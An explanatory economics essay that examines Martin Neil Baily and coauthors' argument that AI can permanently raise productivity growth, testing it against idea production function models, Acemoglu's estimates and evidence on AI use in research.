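# Martin Neil Baily and coauthors on whether AI can speed up innovation and raise the growth rate

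## The 2023 essay and its two channels of growth

Artificial intelligence can raise a country's output by helping people do today's work faster and by helping them invent better ways of working, which makes output grow faster in later years too. Martin Neil Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek made the case for both in *Machines of mind*, an essay that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published in May 2023. Their claim about invention is bolder because they expect the rise in the growth rate to last "in perpetuity".

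Baily is a productivity economist and a senior fellow emeritus at Brookings who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers from August 1999 to January 2001. *Martin Neil Baily Résumé* (2026) lists a 1972 article on the costs and returns of research and development, a 1985 study of innovation in US industry, and a 1988 book with A.K. Chakrabarti on innovation and the productivity crisis. He has worked on AI since 2023. Brynjolfsson directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Korinek is an economics professor at the University of Virginia. The AI company Anthropic announced that he is on leave to do economic research at the Anthropic Institute.

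The three did not mark who wrote which parts of the essay, so none of its claims can be attributed to Baily alone. He and Aidan Kane put the point about invention more cautiously in *How will AI affect productivity?* (2024), an explainer for Brookings. They wrote that if AI can speed up science, the gain will add to what businesses get from using AI directly.

### Level effects and growth effects

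Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rises when workers get more equipment or better training. It also rises when the same workers produce more with the same equipment. Economists attribute that gain to total factor productivity (TFP), which they use as a measure of technology. Baily and Kane put recent growth in US labour productivity at about 1.5% a year, compared with more than 3% in the early 2000s. In the 2023 essay, Baily and his coauthors put much of the blame for America's economic troubles on slow TFP growth.

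A new technology can have a level effect, which is a one-time rise in productivity after which growth returns to its old rate, or a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in productivity's growth rate. Take an economy that produces $100 an hour and grows 2% a year. Without any new technology, it reaches $122 after ten years and $269 after fifty. A level effect of 10% raises those figures to $134 and $296. A growth effect that raises the rate to 2.5% instead gives $128 after ten years and $344 after fifty, overtaking the level effect after about twenty years.

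Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI at the crossroads* that the light bulb had a level effect. Productivity grew faster while electric lighting spread, and the boost faded once the market was saturated.

### More efficient production

The essay's production channel is a level effect. If AI makes office workers, doctors or programmers more efficient, the economy produces more with the same people. To get from there to a figure for the whole economy, the authors use Hulten's theorem, a 1978 result by Charles Hulten, an economist with whom Baily later wrote on manufacturing. In a competitive economy, a productivity gain in one sector raises total productivity by the size of the gain multiplied by the sector's share of the economy. The authors suppose that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive over a decade or two, and that cognitive work accounts for about 60%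 of value added:

30% × 60% = 18%

Axios' *What AI means for growth, incomes and inflation* estimates that the gain would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it arrived over ten years. That would more than double the 1.5% growth the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was projecting at the time.

Baily and his coauthors offer both inputs as illustrations, and both look generous. In the studies they cite, programmers and writers finished some tasks twice as fast, but the one study of a real workplace, a call centre, found an average gain of 14%, with gains over 30% only among the least experienced staff. They also call a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% of global GDP "reasonable", though it is well under half their own 18%.

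Another objection is that the 60% share may be too high. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, an Anthropic Institute working paper, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) count 62.4% of American workers in cognitive occupations, but they assume that labour earns 60% of national income, with the rest going to owners of capital. Multiplying these figures puts cognitive labour at about 37% of the economy. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since cognitive workers tend to earn more than others, but at 37% the same 30% gain would raise TFP by 11%. In their model, output per hour could still rise by close to 18% if AI assists workers instead of replacing them and investors keep adding capital until its return is back to normal.

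Hulten's theorem is also an approximation that is most accurate for small changes. As cognitive work gets cheaper, it may take up a smaller share of spending, and further gains in it would then add less to overall productivity. With the degree of substitution between tasks that Korinek and colleagues assume, the essay's inputs yield about 17% instead of 18%, a small correction compared with the doubts about those inputs.

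Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, used a version of the same theorem and got a total of less than 1%, which shows how much the inputs matter. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers: tasks exposed to AI make up 20% of GDP, firms can profitably automate 23% of those, the average saving is 27%, and an adjustment for labour's share of costs multiplies the result by 53.5%. The product is a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years. An earlier draft had 0.71%, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution converted to 0.07% a year.

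Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to below 0.55%, because many of the remaining tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. He still gave roughly that figure when he spoke to *Fortune* in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*).

The essay's total is about 27 times Acemoglu's, and nearly all of the gap comes from coverage. The two estimates assume similar effects on a task once someone uses AI for it, with a 30% gain in the essay and a 27% saving in Acemoglu's work. Baily and colleagues apply their gain to 60% of the economy, while Acemoglu applies his saving to less than 5% of tasks and then scales it down further for labour's share. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula with wider coverage and a larger saving, and arrived at 6.8% over ten years.

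Korinek and colleagues give starting values for mid-2026. They put the tasks that AI affects at 14% of the economy's total, and assume that people use AI for about 10% of the instances of those tasks, with a gain of roughly 30 to 45% each time. Multiplying these together and by labour's 60% share gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4% so far. That is around half of what Acemoglu expects over a decade, so his estimate now looks low. It is also a very small part of the 18% total, which would require AI to reach practically all cognitive work.

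Acemoglu's 0.66% figure does not count faster science, because his formula includes the cost of performing existing tasks but not the speed at which researchers make discoveries. Marginal Revolution objected in 2024 that a ten-year window rules out gains from better science. The figure is therefore an alternative to the essay's 18%, but it is not evidence against the essay's claim about innovation.

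### Faster innovation

Cognitive workers also produce the discoveries that make later work more productive. If AI makes them more efficient at this, Baily and colleagues argue, technology advances faster and the growth rate itself goes up. Their example starts from productivity growth of 2% a year and supposes that the cognitive labour behind it becomes 20% more productive:

2% × 1.20 = 2.4%

They concede that nobody would notice the difference in a single year, because the business cycle swamps it. Its force comes from compounding.

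Baily and colleagues put more emphasis on faster innovation as they revised the essay. In the version they posted on 5 May 2023, it was simply the second channel. Five days later they called it "ultimately more important" and added that growth would keep accelerating if AI were also improving AI. They also made the title more cautious, changing it from how generative AI "will power the coming productivity boom" to "the case for" such a boom.

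The calculation assumes that growth rises in exact proportion to the productivity of the people behind it, and that all of the work behind growth speeds up, including the parts that are not cognitive. A biologist who writes up results 20% faster still has to wait for the cells to grow. Baily and his coauthors do not explain why they use 20% here after using 30% for production, and the only measurement of research productivity they cite is Korinek's estimate that language models could make economists 10–20% more productive. They also give no argument that the effect would last "in perpetuity", which requires that new ideas do not get harder to find as old ones accumulate.

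They define innovation broadly, to include the work of scientists who do research and development and also, "perhaps more importantly", that of managers who bring new inventions into use across the economy. This makes the channel larger, since far more people manage than do research, but it also combines two effects that should be considered separately. Suppose AI cuts the time managers take to adopt a typical invention from ten years to five, while scientists keep inventing at the old pace. Productivity ends up five years ahead of its former path, which at 2% growth makes it about 10% higher, but then it grows at 2% again. Faster adoption alone therefore has only a level effect. For a growth effect, scientists would also have to produce inventions faster.

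Even a real acceleration might be hard to see in official figures. Statisticians sometimes value cognitive work by the hours that go into it, so the figures can't show any gain in productivity. Baily and colleagues call these unmeasured gains "silent productivity growth" and expect them in both channels. They have a point about measurement, but it also makes their forecast harder to test, since low measured growth could mean either that AI has done little or that the statistics have missed its effects.

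### Checking the arithmetic

Baily and his coauthors write that raising annual growth from 2% to 2.4% would leave the economy 5% larger after ten years. An economy that starts at 100 would reach 121.9 at 2% growth and 126.8 at 2.4%, which is 4.0% larger. The 5% figure fits only if one measures the 4.9-point gap against the economy's starting size, which is not how most readers would understand the sentence.

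The baseline in the essay's chart of the next twenty years is the CBO's projection of 1.5% productivity growth a year, which the authors say adds up to 33%. Growth at that rate actually adds up to 34.7% over twenty years, and to 33% over nineteen. A second line adds the 18% gain from more efficient production, phased in over ten years. A third line also raises the yearly growth rate by one full percentage point to account for extra innovation, and the authors describe the result as a near doubling of output. The table rebuilds these three lines and adds a fourth, which instead follows the authors' own rule that 20% more productive innovators raise the growth rate by a fifth.

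| Path | Growth per year | One-time gain | Total rise after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5% | none | 35% |
| Level effect alone | 1.5% | 18% | 59% |
| Level plus growth, as in the chart | 2.5% | 18% | 93% |
| Level plus growth, by the 20% rule | 1.8% | 18% | 69% |

The near doubling depends on growth rising by a full percentage point, but the rule gives a smaller increase. In the worked example, innovators become a fifth more productive, which adds a fifth of 1.5%, or 0.3 points. Even if they gained the 30% that the authors assume for production, growth would rise by only 0.45 points. A full point would require the labour behind innovation to become about 67% more productive, more than three times the gain in the worked example. The authors give no reason for assuming such a large gain. They do call the chart schematic, and 67% is not an absurd figure for what AI might one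 day do for research, but it is a much stronger assumption than the one they explain.

The choice also determines how soon faster innovation could become the more important channel. If faster innovation adds one percentage point to annual growth, its contribution passes the 18% from more efficient production after about 17 years, just inside the range of the chart. If it adds 0.3 points, that takes about 56 years.

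## Does more productive research raise growth permanently?

The gains from faster innovation overtake those from more efficient production only if innovation stays faster for decades, and Baily and his coauthors expect it to stay faster for ever. In their example, AI makes the people behind innovation 20% more productive, so innovations arrive 20% faster and growth is 20% faster from then on. But even if innovations arrive faster at first, growth may not stay higher. That depends on how today's discoveries affect the difficulty of making later ones, and working it out requires an equation that Baily and his coauthors do not give.

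### The idea production function

Economists call this equation the idea production function. It gives the speed at which new ideas appear:

dA/dt = δ(qL)^λ A^φ

A is the stock of ideas, which represents the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much researchers add to it each year. L is the number of researchers. Research productivity, q, is the effective effort each one supplies, and it is the term that AI raises. The constant δ only sets the scale.

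The two exponents matter most. λ measures the returns to added research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the flow of ideas, and if it is lower, the flow less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. φ measures how past ideas affect new ones. It is positive if old discoveries help researchers make new ones, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so that each new one takes more work.

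Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth = δ(qL)^λ / A^(1−φ)

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, λ and φ both equal 1, so the bottom of the fraction is always 1 and growth is simply δqL. A 20% rise in q therefore makes growth permanently 20% faster, which matches the essay's arithmetic. The same rule applies to L, so doubling the number of researchers should double the growth rate. But US income per person has grown at around 2% a year for 150 years, while the number of researchers has risen enormously.

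Charles Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out the main alternative, semi-endogenous growth, in which φ is below 1. As ideas accumulate, the bottom of the fraction rises, and growth slows unless research effort rises too. Growth is steady only when top and bottom rise at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows by n a year, this gives:

long-run growth = λn / (1−φ)

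q has dropped out. A one-time gain in q lifts the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate where it was.

Jones considers a close parallel to AI when he asks whether better researchers could take the place of more researchers. He supposes that each year of schooling makes a researcher 5% more productive. Twenty years of schooling then makes every generation of researchers more productive than untrained workers by the same fixed amount, so the gain does not compound from one generation to the next. At that rate, an AI tool that makes researchers 20% more productive is worth a little under four extra years of school.

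Adding investment to the model does not make the effect on growth permanent. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) combines semi-endogenous research with saving and capital, and population growth still drives long-run growth in its model. The saving rate and the share of resources going to research mainly determine levels.

### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether growth keeps pace with research effort. For the whole US economy, they used TFP growth since the 1930s and measured effort as investment in intellectual property divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which is roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. In Romer's case, growth divided by that number should be constant. They found that the ratio had fallen sharply, because effort rose many times over while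 growth held steady or declined. They call it research productivity, but unlike q, it also falls when problems get harder and researchers are as capable as ever.

Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Chip density grew by a steady 35% a year from 1971, but by the end of the period maintaining that rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in 1971. Similarly, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year shows little trend since 1970, though research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per researcher fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then recovered somewhat.

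If λ is 1, these data also give 1−φ, the percentage by which growth per researcher falls when A rises by 1%. Jones puts it at about 3 for the whole economy, which makes φ about −2. Bloom and his coauthors tried two other ways of adjusting for wages in the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019) and got 2.5 and 2.6. Estimates for individual fields vary far more. The appendix gives 0.2 for Moore's law and over 6 for corn yields on one measure of research. For cotton, one measure gives a negative value, meaning that research got easier.

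Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, found the same decline in three decades of data on firms in China and Germany.

Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents research that follows the patents of all US firms over 45 years and finds that patents per unit of research spending have been rising. That would mean ideas are as easy to find as before and something else is holding growth back. The research may well be right about patents, but it gives little support to the essay's claim about productivity. If extra patents have not brought faster growth so far, a tool that helps researchers produce more of them may not either.

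Another problem is that the data identify only the ratio λ/(1−φ), at about 1/3, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that Korinek has revised since the essay. λ and 1−φ could both be large or both be tiny. If both are tiny, new ideas are no harder to find, but extra researchers add almost nothing, perhaps because experiments have to be done one after another. Growth could then hold steady with a fixed number of researchers, as in Romer's model, but a rise in q would also add almost nothing, which weakens the essay's case.

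### What a one-time gain is worth

Suppose that λ = 1, 1−φ = 3, and output per hour rises one for one with A. The number of researchers must be growing by 6% a year for growth to start at 2%. Now suppose AI causes a one-time 20% increase in q.

Growth jumps to 2.4%, as in the essay. But technology soon moves ahead of its old path, and with 1−φ = 3, the difficulty of further progress rises with the cube of A. Once A is 6.3% above the old path, research is 20% harder (1.063³ ≈ 1.2), which cancels the gain in q. The table compares this growth path with one that stays at 2.4%.

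| Years after the gain | Growth rate if the boost fades | Extra productivity if the boost fades | Extra productivity if the boost lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 2.1% | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 22% |
| Eventually | 2.0% | 6.3% | no limit |

(The lasting gain after ten years is 4.1% instead of the earlier 4.0% because the equation compounds continuously.)

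If the boost to growth fades, half of it is gone after ten years. Over that first decade, output differs by little more than one percentage point between a fading boost and a lasting one, and it would be very hard to tell from national statistics which was happening. After fifty years, the lasting boost is worth more than three times as much as the fading one. The fading boost leaves the country about three years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That is a large benefit from one tool, but it raises the level of output without permanently raising the growth rate.

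The final figure is sensitive to how quickly ideas get harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that researchers' average ability fell as more people entered the field. Allowing for this raises the ratio λ/(1−φ) from 1/3 to about 3/5, and the eventual gain from 6.3% to 11.6%. Firms would probably also buy more equipment as technology improved, raising output per hour further, but neither this nor the higher ratio makes the growth effect permanent.

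### The managers' part

The idea production function leaves out the managers whom Baily and his coauthors also count as innovators. Faster adoption raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate, and the gain can't exceed the gap between the technology that exists and the technology firms use. If firms adopt inventions ten years after they appear and technology grows by 2% a year, that gap is about 22%, so even instant adoption could add no more than that. Managers who adopted inventions 20% faster would cut the delay to a little over eight years and add about 3.4%.

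That ceiling would hold even if Romer were right about research. So the larger the share of innovation that Baily and his coauthors credit to managers, the less of the boost can be permanent. Faster adoption might also help science by getting better instruments into laboratories sooner, but that is another one-time improvement in research, and with φ below 1 its effect on growth also fades.

### If AI keeps improving

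All of this assumes that AI improves research once and then stops, which Baily and his coauthors did not expect. They wrote in 2023 that progress would continue beyond the current wave of generative AI, and cited an estimate that the computing power used to train leading systems had doubled every six months over the previous decade. If q keeps growing, long-run growth becomes:

λ × (growth of researcher numbers + growth of q) / (1−φ)

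In the worked example, q would have to grow by 1.2% a year after the initial jump to hold growth at 2.4%. Raising growth by a full percentage point, as in the essay's chart, would require q to grow by 3% a year. Over fifty years, q would rise by a further 80% or so at the slower rate and more than quadruple at the faster one. For a few decades, 1.2% a year seems modest given how quickly AI improves. This is the best defence of the essay's forecast, but it requires an endless series of efficiency gains instead of a single one, and doubling the computing power behind a model does not double what a researcher can do with it.

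The 1.2% figure also depends on the number of researchers continuing to grow by 6% a year, which is unlikely. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950. Most of the rest came from rising education, a growing share of people in research and a better match of people to jobs, and none of these trends can continue indefinitely. He concludes that growth could slow markedly. If researcher numbers grew by only 1% a year, AI could help research a great deal without raising the growth rate, because q would have to rise by 5% a year just to keep growth at 2%, and by 6.2% to reach 2.4%.

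In *What if we could automate invention?*, Clancy explains more concretely what a steadily rising q involves, using a 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones. In the model, inventing something requires completing all of many different tasks. When machines take over some tasks, more people work on the rest. Clancy compares it to a class project in which nobody may leave until every student has finished.

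In his example, the population grows by 0.7% a year and machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year. The labour available for each human task then grows by 3% a year, and technology advances at a faster but steady pace. That pace depends on how fast automation proceeds, not on the share of tasks already automated, as long as some tasks still need people. If automation stops at 50% or even 90% of tasks, the extra growth eventually stops too.

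Clancy thinks this fits the computer age, when software took over one research task after another and growth was steady or slowing. His reasoning also lets the required growth of q be expressed as a rate of automation. To hold growth at 2.4% in the worked example, machines would have to take over about 1.2% of the remaining research tasks every year, leaving people with 55% of today's tasks after fifty years. To add the full extra point of growth, they would have to take over 3% a year, leaving people with 22%. These results would change if machines could do everything, or if researchers could easily substitute the tasks machines do well for those they cannot do.

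### Other models of AI-assisted research

AI may also change how research works, in ways that a single number q does not capture. Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, divide innovation into two stages. AI first condenses existing knowledge, and human researchers then combine what is left into new ideas. They need enough material to combine, but too much overwhelms them.

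In the middle case, which Mi and colleagues call an "AI trap", faster AI progress lowers growth per researcher because the filtering removes material that would have proved useful. They give the example of grooved surfaces, which engineers designed for space shuttle runways and others later used to make highways safer. A specialised tool for road engineers might have left out anything about runways. Even in the trap, faster AI progress raises long-run growth in their model, because it is worthwhile to move more people into research. As in Clancy's example, the growth rate depends on how fast AI improves, and Mi and colleagues assume that AI improves at a constant rate for ever.

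When firms compete, AI can also slow growth. In a simulation in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI makes it easier to combine ideas, but beyond a certain level of automation firms combine ideas that are more closely related, and knowledge grows more slowly. Trammell and Korinek describe another model in which AI speeds up one of two stages of invention. New products then replace old ones sooner, so firms earn less from the other stage and invest less in it, and growth falls overall. These models show that more efficient research does not necessarily lead to faster growth, but they don't provide an estimate of how likely a slowdown is.

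The result most favourable to the essay comes from Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, who get a permanent growth effect in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* while keeping φ below 1. In their model, research uses capital, such as computers, as well as people. AI makes research depend more on capital, and capital grows with the economy, so faster growth provides more computing, which speeds up research. This changes the exponents in the idea production function, whereas in the essay's argument AI only raises q.

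To estimate the size of the change, they studied 151 AI models for recognising images and detecting objects, published between 2012 and 2021. They compared how much computing power and researchers' skill each contributed to performance. This research was about five times as capital-intensive as current US science and engineering. They calculate that if all American research became that capital-intensive, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the past 70 years.

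That is a lot to conclude from two tasks in computer vision, a field in which one can run an experiment by buying more computing time. A chemist or a drug company often cannot. The result also depends on φ. With κ as the exponent on research capital and γ as the exponent on researchers, long-run growth in their model is:

n(κ + γ) / (1 − κ − φ)

To illustrate the effect of capital on growth, Baily and coauthors set γ at 2/5 and φ at 1/2, which means that past ideas make new ones considerably easier to find. Raising κ from 0.05 to 0.20 then doubles long-run growth, but with the φ of −2 that Jones draws from the US record, it raises growth by only 40%. Trammell and Korinek get a rise of 50% at a similar value of φ even when machines replace human researchers altogether, provided people still do the rest of the economy's work.

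## Is generative AI an invention in the method of invention?

For AI to raise growth through research, it has to make researchers much more productive, and ideally keep doing so. Economists call a tool or practice that makes research itself more efficient an invention in the method of invention. In 2025 Baily, Kane and two Federal Reserve Board economists, David Byrne and Paul Soto, asked whether generative AI is one. They think it is, but most of their evidence shows that researchers use AI, not that they discover more with it.

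### From hybrid corn to machine learning

The phrase comes from the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who in *The Nineteenth Century* (1925) called "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of that century. He meant that people, who had always invented things slowly and without expecting to, had learned to do it on purpose. Whitehead stressed that a scientific idea still has to be turned into a usable product. German universities and technical schools trained professionals to do this, so progress no longer had to wait for a genius.

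In *Hybrid Corn*, Zvi Griliches (1957) applied the idea to a single technique. Breeders self-pollinated corn for four or more years to get pure but weak lines. They then crossed unrelated lines, which restored the plants' vigour and sometimes produced much better corn than before. No hybrid suited every region, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing". Iowa's farmers planted 6% of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90% in 1940, while southern states got suitable hybrids much later.

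Corn also shows a limit on what such a method can do for growth. Bloom and his coauthors studied corn yields in decades when breeders had long been using hybrids. They found that, by one measure, research on yields was getting harder about twice as fast as research in the economy as a whole. The method had made better corn possible, but breeders still needed more and more research to keep yields growing.

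Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, applied the concept to AI. They pointed out that a research tool can be revolutionary and still be narrow. The OncoMouse, a genetically engineered laboratory mouse, changed biomedical research but is no use to an aerospace engineer. A general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor, spreads across many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. They argued that deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI, might be both a revolutionary research tool and a general-purpose technology, because researchers in many fields spend much of their time on classification and prediction.

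Their own data were counts of papers and patents on AI from 1990 to 2015, which showed that work on learning systems shifted quickly towards applications after 2009. They thought AI's effect on innovation might eventually outweigh its direct effect on production, a view also expressed in the 2023 essay. Their opening example was Atomwise, a start-up that used neural networks to predict which molecules might work as drugs. At the time, no drug found in this way had reached the market.

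### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

In *Generative AI at the crossroads*, Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto classify technologies by how long they raise growth. The light bulb has only a level effect, meaning a one-time gain in productivity. The dynamo is their example of a general-purpose technology. Factories used to drive their machines with belts from a central steam engine, and replacing the belts with wires gave a one-time saving in energy. But wires also let owners rearrange the whole factory. Each follow-on invention like this has its own level effect, and growth stays high as long as people keep making new ones.

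Baily and his coauthors use the microscope as their example of an invention in the method of invention. They expect such tools to bring a sustained rise in growth by making research cheaper. But if ideas keep getting harder to find, cheaper research may eventually raise only the level of output, not its growth rate.

The strongest evidence for calling generative AI a general-purpose technology is its continued improvement. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, the 2026 journal version of work by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, cites an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. It also notes that a $299 graphics processor from 2024 does about 50 times as much computing as a $349 one from 2007. Follow-on inventions include coding assistants and AI agents. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the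 end of 2025, but only 13% used it every day.

They look for four kinds of help with research. For each, the table gives an older example from their list and one thing generative AI can do.

| Kind of help | Older example | Use of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Compound microscope | Repairing flawed parts of a telescope image |
| Analysis | Mainframe computer | Detecting sentiment in large collections of text |
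| Organization | Corporate research laboratory | Testing drugs on a "digital twin", a computer model of the real thing |
| Communication | Printing press | Drafting literature reviews and grant applications |

Some of these are more convincing than others. Older methods of repairing an image assume that nature changes smoothly from one point to the next. A generative model instead uses what it has learned from other images, and it usually does better. But the repaired part is still a guess. Astronomers may most want to see galaxies unlike any in the training data, and the guess is likely to be worst for those.

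As an example of analysis, Baily and his coauthors cite a 2017 study, published five years before ChatGPT, that found historical biases in large bodies of text. They concede that, strictly speaking, the underlying language model detects sentiment and the generative part only reports the result. They also leave open whether drafting with AI saves researchers any time once they have checked and edited the text.

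### What the indicators measure

Baily and his coauthors use patents, Claude conversations and company earnings calls to find out whether researchers have taken up generative AI, but none of the three is a count of discoveries.

The US patent office's index of AI-related patents began climbing in 2018 and has been 50% above its earlier level since 2019. Baily and colleagues connect the rise with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. But the patent office tends to take around two years to grant a patent, so inventors probably filed many of the patents issued in 2018 before the transformer existed. The index also levelled off three years before ChatGPT came out, so the rise cannot reflect scientists' use of chatbots.

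Patents for language, vision and speech systems rose even more. The four economists take this as a sign that generative AI was responsible, but machine-learning researchers had been working on all three for years. In any case, these are patents on AI itself. They show that more people were inventing AI systems, but they would not necessarily include a drug or an alloy that someone found with AI's help.

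The figures on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, come closer to the question. Anthropic sorted millions of conversations by the work task they resembled. *Generative AI at the crossroads* compares each occupation's share of prompts with its share of employment:

| Occupations | Share of prompts | Share of employment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 37.2% | 3.4% | 10.9 |
| Life, physical and social science | 6.4% | 0.9% | 7.1 |
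| Architecture and engineering | 4.5% | 1.7% | 2.6 |

Scientists seem to use Claude about seven times as much as you would expect from their numbers. But the method infers occupations from tasks. It divides the prompts for each task equally among all the occupations that perform it, so a student asking for help with a statistical model may count partly as a scientist.

Most of this use also has little to do with discovery. The tasks that Baily and his coauthors link to scientific discovery make up 0.9% of all prompts, about a seventh of the scientists' share. Almost half of that 0.9% comes from one task, which covers mathematical models of business problems as well as scientific ones.

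For the third indicator, they searched transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors, for AI terms within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover". The number of companies with a match jumped in 2023 to about 60 a quarter. That is a small share of the thousands of listed companies, and a match doesn't necessarily mean that a company had found anything. They quote two companies. Wiley, a publisher, had used AI to expand the chemical databases it sells to scientists. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, expected AI to take "maybe 5 years plus" to transform areas such as biology.

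### The materials-science study

Early versions of the work cited what looked like direct evidence. A 2024 paper by Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, purported to show that generative AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. In May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and had asked for the paper's withdrawal. Acemoglu and his MIT colleague David Autor, both thanked in the paper, added that nobody should rely on its findings.

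Baily and his coauthors removed the citation and explained why in a footnote. They added that credible evidence on how generative AI affects the efficiency of scientific research would be "a timely contribution". Their response was fair, but without the citation they had no study that measured discoveries.

The 2026 article mentions neither the study nor the need for better evidence. Baily and colleagues write that there is now "substantial suggestive evidence" that generative AI has enhanced research performance, but they cite the same patents, Claude conversations and earnings calls as before, which cannot show that AI has had this effect.

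### A bolder forecast

The forecast also changed between versions. In June 2025 the four economists wrote that generative AI would raise productivity growth only if it contributed more than the fading effects of earlier information technology. In the abstracts of July and September 2025, they predicted that it would raise the "level" of productivity. They added in the September version of *Generative AI at the crossroads* that its contribution to growth depends on how fast the economy reaches that level. By 2026 they expected "higher labour productivity growth".

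These forecasts are compatible, since an economy moving to a higher level of productivity grows faster until it gets there. But the emphasis has moved towards growth, while they describe the evidence more modestly. In 2025 they found "substantial evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an invention in the method of invention, but in the 2026 abstract they call the evidence "suggestive". The forecast therefore depends mostly on the classification. They reason that technologies of these two kinds have raised growth for long periods, so generative AI should too. Even the 2026 version is more cautious than the 2023 essay, because "extended periods" of faster growth are much less than growth that stays higher "in perpetuity".

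The article also lists five headwinds, and the most serious for the growth claim is that AI may only replace the fading gains from earlier computing. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year and half a percentage point of that comes from older information technology, including machine learning. If that half point disappears and generative AI adds half a point, growth stays at 1.5%, although the country is richer than it would have been without AI. The 2023 essay's chart adds a full point from AI to a steady 1.5% baseline, which brings growth to 2.5%. If the baseline fell by half a point, the same contribution from AI would bring growth to only 2%.

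Two of the other headwinds concern delay. Companies that did not start out as digital businesses have to reorganise before AI is much use to them, which is why earlier kinds of AI spread slowly outside the technology sector. Complementary investment also takes time. Engineers had worked out the fundamentals of modern computing by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity came about fifty years later.

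Investors may also build too many data centres, just as telecommunications companies laid too much optical fibre in the 1990s. One consulting firm estimated that by late 2002 only 10% of the long-distance fibres in Europe and North America carried signals.

The last headwind is specific to science. Researchers disagree about whether generative AI learns the rules underlying its data or only a "bag of heuristics", and a system that learned only heuristics could not formulate a scientific law. In 2025 Baily and his coauthors also quoted a critical evaluation of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana. In that evaluation, coding errors ruined 42% of the agent's experiments, and the agent presented well-known ideas as new.

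### Discoveries and their effects in 2026

Doubts about whether AI can do original research look much weaker after the autumn of 2026, at least in mathematics. In September an unreleased OpenAI system proved that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time, settling a question that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI published the proof, with a version that a computer can check, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also reports the problem as solved. The work used up to 10,000 AI agents over about 88 hours and cost millions of dollars in computing, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

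In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the proof-checking software, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

These are actual discoveries, so they are better evidence that generative AI can improve research than anything in Baily's articles. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field, because it needs no laboratory and a computer can check every step of a proof. We also can't tell from famous proofs how much more productive the average researcher has become.

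Figures on researchers' output are harder to interpret. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition, about twice as many as previous editions drew. Its programme committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Some of the extra papers surely contain new ideas, but the doubling of submissions does not mean that the field is producing ideas twice as fast.

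Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the 180% figure, programmers did more than twice as much coding per release as before. Downloads did not keep up with coding either. Measuring AI's effect by the amount of code would overstate it several times over, and counting scientific papers could easily lead to the same mistake.

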